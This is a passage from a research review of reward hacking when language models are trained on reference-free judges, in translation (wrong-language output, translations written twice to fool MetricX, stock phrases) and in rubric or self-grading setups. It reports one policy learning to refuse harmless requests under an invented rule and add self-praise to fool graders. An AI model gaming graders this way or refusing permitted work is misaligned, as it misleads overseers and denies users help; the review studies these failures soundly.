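COMET-QE and UniTE are old judges, so the same failure might not occur with a stronger one. Liu and colleagues tested this with MetricX-24, run without references. They used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model adapted for translation among more than 100 languages. The training data had 250 source sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions, and left out directions that the model already translated well or could barely translate.

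The evaluation covered 1,414 translation directions into or out of seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The table compares the original model with one trained on MetricX alone and one trained on MetricX plus a check that gave wrong-language outputs the lowest possible reward. The two quality scores are for translation out of the seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in every language into word pieces with the same tool.

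| Measure | Before training | MetricX only | MetricX and language check | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83.0 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| spBLEU | 15.73 | 1.47 | 12.38 | n/a |
| xCOMET, with wrong-language outputs set to zero | 65.73 | 0.01 | 70.84 | n/a |

After training on MetricX alone, a model that had usually written in the requested language rarely did so. Its spBLEU for translation into the seven languages also fell, from 18.81 to 3.27. The xCOMET figure is close to zero only because of the rule for wrong-language outputs. Without that rule, xCOMET can give such outputs high scores. In one example, a Korean translation scored 97.90 out of 100 when the requested language was Chinese.

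The rise from 7.67% to 92.43% is strong evidence that MetricX often scored wrong-language outputs above the model's other attempts, which are all that GRPO compares them with. If MetricX had merely not penalized the error, its scores would not have pushed the model so far toward it. But in these directions the other attempts were often poor, so fluent text in a language the model handled better might easily have scored higher. The rise therefore doesn't establish that MetricX would usually score a wrong-language output above a correct translation.

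In many of the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the model wrote in a language close to the one requested, such as Portuguese instead of Spanish or Slovak instead of Polish. In others, it wrote Italian instead of German, or Japanese instead of Chinese. MetricX, which scores translations from 0 (perfect) to −25 (worst), gave the Portuguese output −1.85 and the Slovak output −3.52.

Some outputs weren't translations. One source sentence describes how the company Ring began after its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage. The model paraphrased it in English instead of translating it into Chinese. MetricX gave the paraphrase a score of −0.66 and a Japanese version of the same sentence −3.59.

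Liu and colleagues report that some trained models repeated the source, but they don't count copies and paraphrases separately from other wrong-language outputs. A developer therefore can't tell from the 92.43% figure how much of the failure was copying and how much was translation into a third language.

### A translation that acts as its own reference

In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on the QE score alone. It learned to exploit the score by writing its translation twice. In the printed example, it translates a sentence into Chinese, adds a label that means "Chinese translation", and repeats the translation word for word.

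The trick works because MetricX-24 is a hybrid judge, trained on examples with and without a reference. When there was a reference, it came after the source and the translation in a single piece of text. If a model repeats its translation, the judge receives the source followed by two identical texts. Liu and colleagues explain that the judge then treats the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matches perfectly.

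The small model did this in 100% of cases, while Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B never did. Size may not be the only reason, because the models also differ in their original training. The hybrid-format explanation fits the judge's design, but a run with CometKiwi, which never uses a reference when scoring, would test it more directly. If the small model still learned to repeat itself, the hybrid format could not be the whole cause.

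This error is easy to overlook in tests of judges, because someone who plants omissions or wrong numbers in translations has no particular reason to try writing a translation twice. The error comes from how the judge receives its input rather than from a failure to compare meanings, so a developer could improve the judge's accuracy on ordinary translations without fixing it.

### What the length figures say about missing and added content

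Under MetricX alone, the average output was 40 tokens long, compared with 62 for the references. Because the language changed, the shorter length doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the content was missing. Tokens are the pieces a model divides text into, and some languages need far more of them than others to express the same meaning.

To filter their data, Liu and colleagues set length limits for each language from token counts in FLORES-101, a test set with the same sentences in every language. The limits were 10 to 50 tokens for English, 20 to 90 for German, 50 to 230 for Hindi and 50 to 250 for Bengali. A complete English translation could therefore have a fraction of the tokens of the Bengali translation that the user had asked for. We can't tell from the drop to 40 tokens how much the translations omitted, if anything.

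The model trained with the language check is a better test, because about 96% of its outputs were in the right language. Its outputs averaged 79 tokens, 27% more than the references, so there is no sign of widespread omission. But the check did not restore quality. Compared with the original model, xCOMET rose by about five points while spBLEU fell by more than three. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation, meaning that the model added content that is not in the source.

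Their examples support this. One English sentence says only that a doctor discovered a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in a region of South Africa. The Spanish output adds that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and must be treated with specific medicines, and MetricX gave it −3.11. In the Ring example, a Chinese output omits the fact that the founder couldn't hear his doorbell and adds a made-up business that attracts customers with doorbells. That output scored −3.70.

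The original model's outputs averaged 83 tokens, slightly more than after training, so the lengths alone don't show that training increased over-translation. A few very long outputs could have inflated that starting average. Results from Liu and colleagues' full reward, WALAR, are better evidence. WALAR also checks that source words have counterparts in the translation, and training with it reduced the average length to 65 tokens and raised spBLEU to 18.11.

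### Omissions and stock phrases in speech translation

Omissions appear more directly in speech translation. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a system that translates English while the speaker is still talking. Their version of GRPO rewarded it for a good MetricX score and low delay. They used references to divide the output into sentences but don't specify whether MetricX also received them, so the reward may not have been reference-free.

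Ouyang and colleagues manually compared 100 outputs from before and after training. The trained system was smoother in 28% of cases and more faithful to the source in another 10%, but in 6% it left something out. In one case, it kept a speaker's warning that parts of a program might contain errors but dropped the reason: those parts were grayed out. The researchers think that MetricX's emphasis on fluency sometimes leads the model to skip minor details.

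The delay reward could also explain the omissions, since skipping a detail could help a system keep up with a speaker. They also don't report how many omissions training removed, so the 6% isn't a net increase. The figure gives reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that MetricX encourages omissions.

An earlier design of the same system failed worse. It used a program that divided each output among the reference sentences even when they were unrelated. The model learned to fill its translations with polite stock phrases. For the English sentence "There is a technique element too", it produced the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored this translation −0.53, which is almost perfect. A sentence about how a project manager helps a product owner became several variations on "Okay, I understand" and scored −0.83.

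This complicates the earlier finding that MetricX-24 reacts strongly to an unrelated source. Gain and colleagues tested it on ordinary sentences. A judge can do well on those and still give high scores to a few unusual phrases, which training then pushes the translation model to produce. Ouyang and colleagues give only these two examples and don't report how often such outputs occurred, so the problem may have affected only some translations.

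### Vague paraphrase, with and without references

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards on German-to-English translation and on English-Chinese translation in both directions. Two of the rewards were COMET, which uses references, and CometKiwi, which does not. When either was the only measure of translation quality, its score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. Ye and colleagues report that the model exploited the reward by writing vague paraphrases or copying words from the source.

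The COMET run shows that including a reference in the reward doesn't necessarily prevent this divergence. It is harder to tell how much translation quality actually suffered, because Ye and colleagues don't count vague or copied outputs, and BLEU also penalizes accurate translations that use different words from the reference. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe translation quality as improving under every reward they tried.

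Ouyang and colleagues saw a milder form of the same divergence. When they compared ways of combining the quality and delay rewards, training with their chosen design raised COMET from 0.735 to 0.823 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 43.4. A separate evaluation with the language model Gemini added to their concern about reward hacking. Yet when human raters compared systems trained on four different quality rewards, the one trained on MetricX did best, so a judge can teach a model some errors even when it is the best reward available.

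### Training runs without a takeover

Translation models don't always exploit a reward this much. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues achieved their gains in all 13 languages with NLLB-200, including the 1.3-billion-parameter version that did badly in He and colleagues' low-resource runs. Neither part of their reward checks the output language, and LaBSE, which measures cross-lingual similarity, should give a copy of the source a perfect score. But chrF++ could hardly have improved in every language if the model had drifted into the wrong one.

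The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained a separate small add-on for each target language without changing the original weights, while He and colleagues trained four directions together. They also used different judges and training methods. The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model does not seem to explain the result, because Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four settings, including no penalty, and got similar scores for Basque and Traditional Chinese.

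Most gains were small. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs per language, people preferred the trained model's Traditional Chinese output in 68% of cases and the original model's in 8%. They had no clear preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish. This is some evidence that training did no obvious harm, but 50 pairs are too few to detect a modest rise in a rare error.

Results for two languages were more concerning. For Yoruba, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained 0.12 chrF++ points but lost 0.006 on COMET. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking, though changes that small are weak evidence either way. For Tibetan, translation quality collapsed during a longer run of 10,000 steps, with chrF++ falling from above 20 to below 2. They blame GRPO, which tends to magnify trivial differences once the scores in a group converge. The collapse doesn't point to any particular error that the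 judge rewards.

Yoo and Lee (2024), in *QE-EBM*, also improved translation with CometKiwi, but they trained on human translations in the same updates. They connected CometKiwi directly to the translation model so that they could calculate how each of the model's weights affected the score. BLEU for English to Mongolian rose from 4.16 to as much as 6.64, and COMET rose by more than five points. The human translations may have kept the model from drifting, though Yoo and Lee don't test that or report individual kinds of error.

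### Wrong names and small inventions

In tests, judges often penalize wrong names and numbers only slightly, and using COMET to select high-scoring translations made these errors more common. This suggests that training on a judge's score would also make them more common, but none of these six training studies counted wrong names, wrong numbers or lost negations before and after training.

Overall quality scores would probably not reveal a moderate increase in wrong names. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of sentences with a wrong name doubled from 5% to 10%, and that each wrong name lowered its sentence's chrF++ score by 6 points. The average would fall by only 0.3 points. Smoother wording in other sentences could easily offset that drop, and a judge that barely penalizes wrong names would be unlikely to reveal the increase.

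There are two hints that training on a quality estimator could make models worse at translating names. Google's TranslateGemma mistranslated more names from Japanese into English after training, but that training combined several rewards with other changes. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, in the text it wrote twice, turned USA Gymnastics into a general sports association and the US Olympic Committee into a sports supervisory body. That text still scored −2.91. A model that small may have mistranslated both names before training, too.

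The evidence on small invented details is only slightly better. The tuberculosis example shows that a judge can give a good score to a translation with added facts, and the whisky example shows that it can score one higher than an alternative. He and colleagues list hallucinations among the errors that could still cause overoptimization, but didn't count them because they are hard to detect.

That difficulty probably skews what researchers know toward errors that are easy to count. They have the best evidence of growth for outputs that are the wrong length or in the wrong language, which a program can detect easily. To find a changed name or an invented detail, someone has to compare the output closely with its source.

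### How strong the evidence is for each error

In the table, "shown" means researchers saw the error become established in a model trained on a judge's score. "Suggested" means there is some sign that the error grew, but researchers didn't count it or couldn't rule out another cause. "Not shown" means these studies didn't measure the error, so it may have grown.

| Error | Most direct evidence | References in the reward? | Standing |
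|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target output | Liu and colleagues saw it rise from 7.67% to 92.43% | No | Shown |
| Untranslated copy or paraphrase in the source language | Liu and colleagues report it without a separate count | No | Shown, frequency unknown |
| Translation repeated as its own reference | Liu and colleagues found it in every output of a 0.5B model and in none from 8B models | No | Shown for one small model |
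| Length errors, long and short combined | He and colleagues saw a late surge | No | Shown |
| Stock phrases unrelated to the source | Ouyang and colleagues give two examples from one design | Unclear | Shown, frequency unknown |
| Substantial added content | Liu and colleagues saw xCOMET rise and spBLEU fall with the language check in place | No | Suggested |
| Omission | Ouyang and colleagues found it in 6% of 100 comparisons | Unclear | Suggested |
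| Vague paraphrase | Ye and colleagues saw BLEU fall as the reward rose | With COMET, yes; with CometKiwi, no | Suggested |
| Wrong name | TranslateGemma made more name errors in one direction | In one of several rewards | Not shown for a QE reward alone |
| Small invented detail | Individual examples only | n/a | Not shown |
| Wrong number or lost negation | No counts | n/a | Not shown |

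## Which errors do language models learn from a grader with no answer key?

A language model that grades answers without a key may see only the question and the answer. It may also have a rubric, which provides part of what a reference would, especially if the rubric's author worked from good answers. In self-training, the policy also supplies its own reward, either by judging each of its answers or by rewarding the answer it gives most often, so the questions are the only outside input to the reward.

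The errors also differ from those in translation, because no source sentence determines what the output must contain. Here, an omission is something the question calls for that the answer leaves out. A hallucination is a claim that the facts, or the documents supplied with the question, don't support.

### Graders that see only the question and the answer

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the "gold" model experiment of Gao and colleagues with newer language models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores, then used these models as graders in GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others had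 been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

The graders that didn't reason produced ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually reached the top score of 9 from their own grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

The graders' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict this. The 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter grader with reasoning did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b's scores for policies trained with the smaller grader kept rising throughout training, with a steep rise after 700 to 1,000 steps.

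When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and add text praising its own response. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. In the terms used for translation, this is an extreme omission, because the answer contains nothing the user asked for. It is also a preferred error, because gpt-oss-120b scored such outputs above real attempts.

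Another judge made the same mistake. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The gold judge's prompt already included rules against such tricks, and further changes to it didn't help. Scores from a held-out judge are therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the outputs. The other two policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, so not every model learns a trick this effective.

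Liu, Yu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter grader a rubric for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised the grader's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it, but the policies still learned to exploit the grader. A record of the grader's score on each criterion can show which parts of the rubric it was getting wrong, which an overall score can't.

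### Measuring false credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept such a record. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. For each prompt, they had a rubric of K criteria with weights w₁ to w_K. A grader marks each criterion as met (gₖ = 1) or not met (gₖ = 0), and the reward is

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

A rubric can also contain criteria with negative weights, which earn credit when the answer avoids a fault, but every weight in the training data was positive. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that a program generated from reference answers, so the grader received some of the information in those references but not the references themselves.

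They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each domain had one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which was the gold judge in the previous experiment. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were never used as the reward.

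Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as not met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

An invented rubric for the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" shows how this works.

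| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, previous check | Training grader, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative and explains why | 4 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains the risk to the kidneys with some tablets | 5 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
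| Uses plain language | 2 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The reward rises from 5/19 (0.26) to 17/19 (0.89) because three more criteria, with a total weight of 12, are credited. The whole panel rejects only one of them, the paracetamol criterion, because the answer names the drug without explaining why. That criterion has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. Two panel members also reject the kidney criterion, but only a unanimous rejection counts. Under a majority vote, the rate would be 9/12, or 75%.

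### What the graders wrongly credited

The exploitation rates in the table come from 300 test prompts per domain. The third column gives the share of all criteria that each grader wrongly credited, according to the panel's majority. This share comes from grading the untrained model's answers to 1,000 training prompts per domain.

| Domain | Training grader | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
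|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rate of 63% in science doesn't mean that the policy had already learned to exploit the grader, because a change in the grader's verdict on a borderline criterion from one check to the next also counts as new credit. The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation. Part of it could come from the policy running out of real improvements, which would leave false credit as a larger share of what remained, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the number of wrongly credited criteria grew. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

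Training with the weak grader still improved the policy, at least by the rubric. In medicine, the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

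Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found larger falls in the baseline runs for the repair they propose in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers on benchmarks outside the training data. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

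Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Every science answer from this stage also hit the length limit, so some of the fall may reflect truncated answers. These runs use the same rubric collection and weak grader as those of Mahmoud and colleagues, and the two teams share an author, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

To find out what kinds of mistakes the graders made, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and a smaller model sort the explanations:

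- **Missing conjunct (32.9%).** The criterion requires two things, and the answer contains only one.
- **Topical match (21.1%).** The answer covers the right subject but doesn't make the required claim.
- **Inferred content (17.9%).** The answer never states the claim, and the grader infers it from context.
- **Missing support (16.6%).** The answer makes the main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification.

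Most of the remaining cases were related but different concepts, and a few were incomplete lists. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training.

About 70% of the false credits went to answers that lacked part of the required content, either because they met only part of a criterion or because the grader filled in something they didn't state. These are omissions, like a missing clause in a translation. But with the weak grader, the policy's medical answers became about four times as long. It learned to mention more subjects without saying everything the rubric required about them, which is closer to a vague paraphrase than to a dropped clause.

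The panel is a stronger check on the weak grader than on the strong one. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of medicine and science, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure of agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Because GPT-OSS-120B scored about as well as the panel members, it isn't clear that the panel is right when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits. The answers in this comparison came from GPT-4 models rather than from trained policies, so these figures don't measure how well the graders or the panel handle answers that training has shaped.

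GPT-OSS-120B's exploitation rate might not have stayed flat in a longer run. The medical runs ended before step 500, while policies in the previous experiment needed 700 to 1,000 steps to find the trick that fooled GPT-OSS-120B. The batches and graders differ, so the step counts aren't directly comparable.

### A better grader with the same rubric

Even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would miss faults that the rubric leaves out. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the one trained in medicine under the strong grader. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

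The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives the average over all three.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewards an answer for containing something. Nearly half of the total weight is for specific statements, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy. The rest of the 90.2% is for subjects to mention, items to list, safety disclaimers and style. Only 8.6% of the total is for avoiding faults such as false statements or invented details.

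Suppose longer answers meet 10 percentage points more of the content criteria but 50 points fewer of the criteria about faults. The reward still rises, by 0.902 × 0.10 − 0.086 × 0.50 = 0.047.

The real changes were smaller but went in the same directions. The share of content criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They are easy to add because the same sentence suits almost any medical question. Specific statements rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

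The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers, which contain more claims. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy met more content criteria on a given prompt, it also tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). The rating scale is based on the number of errors, with "1–2 incorrect claims" earning a 5, so a long answer can score lower than a short one with the same share of false claims. Someone who believes everything in the longer answer will still end up with more false beliefs.

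The prompt for judging without a rubric also favored the original model. It told the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, fully accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but the researchers chose it, and a neutral prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original model.

The results also depended on the rubric. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. On its questions, the same judges agreed with each other more often across the two ways of judging, and the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so this comparison doesn't show that training on more balanced ones would help. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubric weights and retrain, so the evidence that the weights cause the decline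 is only correlational. They also ran each configuration only once, and language models supplied all the verdicts in the comparison.

### Rubrics that reward an answer nobody can give

A rubric can also be wrong about what a good answer is. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 tasks that supply a few documents and require a conclusion the documents can't support. The honest answer explains why no such conclusion is possible. Each task has a certificate listing the claims an answer may and may not make, but the model that writes the rubric isn't given it.

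In one task, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19, but the answer must give a single percentage for the chance that the drug works. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gives full credit for "0.0%", as though the lack of trials proved that the drug doesn't work. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

In the full test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes the highest-scoring answer it can. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and a fixed honest one, and Opus 5 checks its own answer against the certificate. A rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one, so the test counts both tolerated errors (equal scores) and preferred errors (higher scores).

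Across 150 tasks, rubrics written by 11 models failed between 8% (Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics written to match the certificates never failed. A certificate partly serves as a reference because it records what a correct answer can claim. The result is therefore direct evidence that a rubric is safer when its author knows the right answer.

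A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered failures on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, although chance could explain the change for Opus 5.

The exact rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues took 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates. Opus 5 found 15 successful attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 34. The other two models also found all 15 that Opus 5 did.

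The experiment does not train a policy. The attacker reads the rubric and tailors its answers to it, whereas a policy in training usually sees only the score. The failure rates therefore show that a capable model can write wrong answers that the grader rewards, but not that a policy would find them during training.

### Biases that researchers planted

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which quirk of the grader caused a change in the policy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known quirk. One grader scored each answer against the rubric, and a second looked for a single irrelevant feature. The reward was

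reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step where the bonus had clearly separated the reward from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

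The last column below gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. For instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, and a model trained without any planted bias scored 33.3. For medicine, those scores were 42.8 and 47.4.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
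| Instruction following | Layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Blessings | Never | n/a |
| Medicine | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Layout | Never | n/a |

Because only the bonus differs between runs, these results are good evidence that a grader's preference can cause both the unwanted feature and the loss of ability. Self-praise did the most damage, although it took longest to appear. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature would have earned the same bonus, but the policy didn't learn to produce it in the time available. Wang and colleagues suspect the feature was too rare in answers to that kind of task.

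General benchmarks could miss the damage. The policy that learned self-praise from instruction following scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. A language model judges Arena-Hard, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may also prefer self-praise.

The planted bonus is large, equal to half of a full rubric score if that score runs from 0 to 1. Natural biases may be weaker, although varying the multiplier between 0.3 and 1.0 didn't change the order in which policies found the features. The features are matters of style, so the experiments don't include a grader that rewards a false claim or a missing fact.

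### Rewards for factual claims

A developer worried about false claims can reward accuracy directly. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks each sentence of the policy's reasoning against supplied evidence. The total reward is the average of those checks plus a reward for a correct final answer. The final-answer reward needs an answer key, which open-ended questions lack.

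Without an answer key, scoring an answer by the share of its sentences that the evidence supports rewards accuracy but not completeness. An answer with four supported sentences out of five scores 0.80. Removing the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1.00, as it should, but so does removing everything except one supported sentence. Keeping the unsupported sentence and adding five obviously true ones raises the score to 0.90. This reward therefore favors omission and padding, while a rubric that lists required content favors long answers with extra claims.

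Padding can also lead an answer away from the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a detailed, accurate answer can score well on factuality even if it is nearly irrelevant. It also rejects a plain language-model grader as the reward, because even the strongest models struggle to assess long answers and can hallucinate when they try.

Developers add terms to the reward to close these gaps. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward based on VeriScore, a tool that extracts and checks claims, with extra terms for detail and relevance to keep the policy from writing very short answers. It also describes an alternative that checks the answer against retrieved documents and gives a single pass or fail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts, rewards for general quality and format, and a length penalty.

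These designs are evidence of which errors developers expect, but they don't measure how often the errors occur. The added terms can also bring back the original problem, because the policy can exploit a reward model that scores general quality without access to the right answer.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model can also judge its own answers, without a second model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems and then judge whether its answers were right. Zhou then trained the model to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each of the two rounds used 128 problems with four answers each. Zhou used an answer key only to check the result.

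On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, explains the difference:

share accepted = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, the acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. So most accepted answers were already wrong, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 0.51. Training widened it to 0.74. By this formula, the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because a policy that is nearly always right produces few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

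Training changed the answers as well as the judge's leniency. When Zhou froze the original model and used it to judge a smaller test set, its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. On the full test set, the rate also rose for models that took no part in training, from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.76 to 0.92 for Gemma 3 12B. The newly accepted answers tended to be shorter and neatly laid out but had the wrong arithmetic. A control run that rewarded matches with the answer key changed the gap between acceptance and accuracy by less than 0.01, so the judge's reward, rather than DPO, caused the gap to widen.

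The low accuracy was artificial because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning. With reasoning, the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13, and no gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the judge's failure wasn't simply ignorance, the problem Krumdick and colleagues found, because Qwen3-4B can solve 93% of these problems when it reasons. It also rejected nearly all the same wrong answers when it had to solve the problem first.

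A coding experiment gave a less artificial example. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, with its normal reasoning, and then chose the one it judged best. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the chosen programs' pass rate on hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the model's acceptance of those programs and their pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that the model can find incorrect programs that it accepts among its own samples, but not that it would learn to write them.

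Models also don't always learn to exploit the grader. In three of five Gemma 3 12B runs that differed only in random seed, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. It didn't rise in the other two. A single run could have shown either outcome, and most experiments in this field use only one.

### Rewarding the most common answer

When answers are short enough to compare exactly, a model can be trained without a judge. *SeRL* (2025) samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. Since the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, this can teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by voting.

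The majority reward reinforces an error when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a policy answers a question eight times, and the correct answer is 12. It answers 18 four times, 12 three times and 20 once. The majority reward is 1 for each 18 and 0 for the rest, so GRPO gives each 18 an advantage of +1 and the other answers, including the correct ones, −1. With an answer key, each 12 would have received +1.29 and the other answers −0.77.

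*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Unlike a translation judge, which misses a fixed set of errors, this reward misses whichever mistake the model makes most often on a given question. Each time the model's answers agree on that mistake, training makes it more common.

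Training runs show the same pattern. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 math competition problems. When the model was rewarded for matching its own most common answer, agreement among its answers rose much faster than when it was rewarded for matching the correct answer, but accuracy didn't rise along with agreement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites work in which this kind of training improved a model at first and then collapsed.

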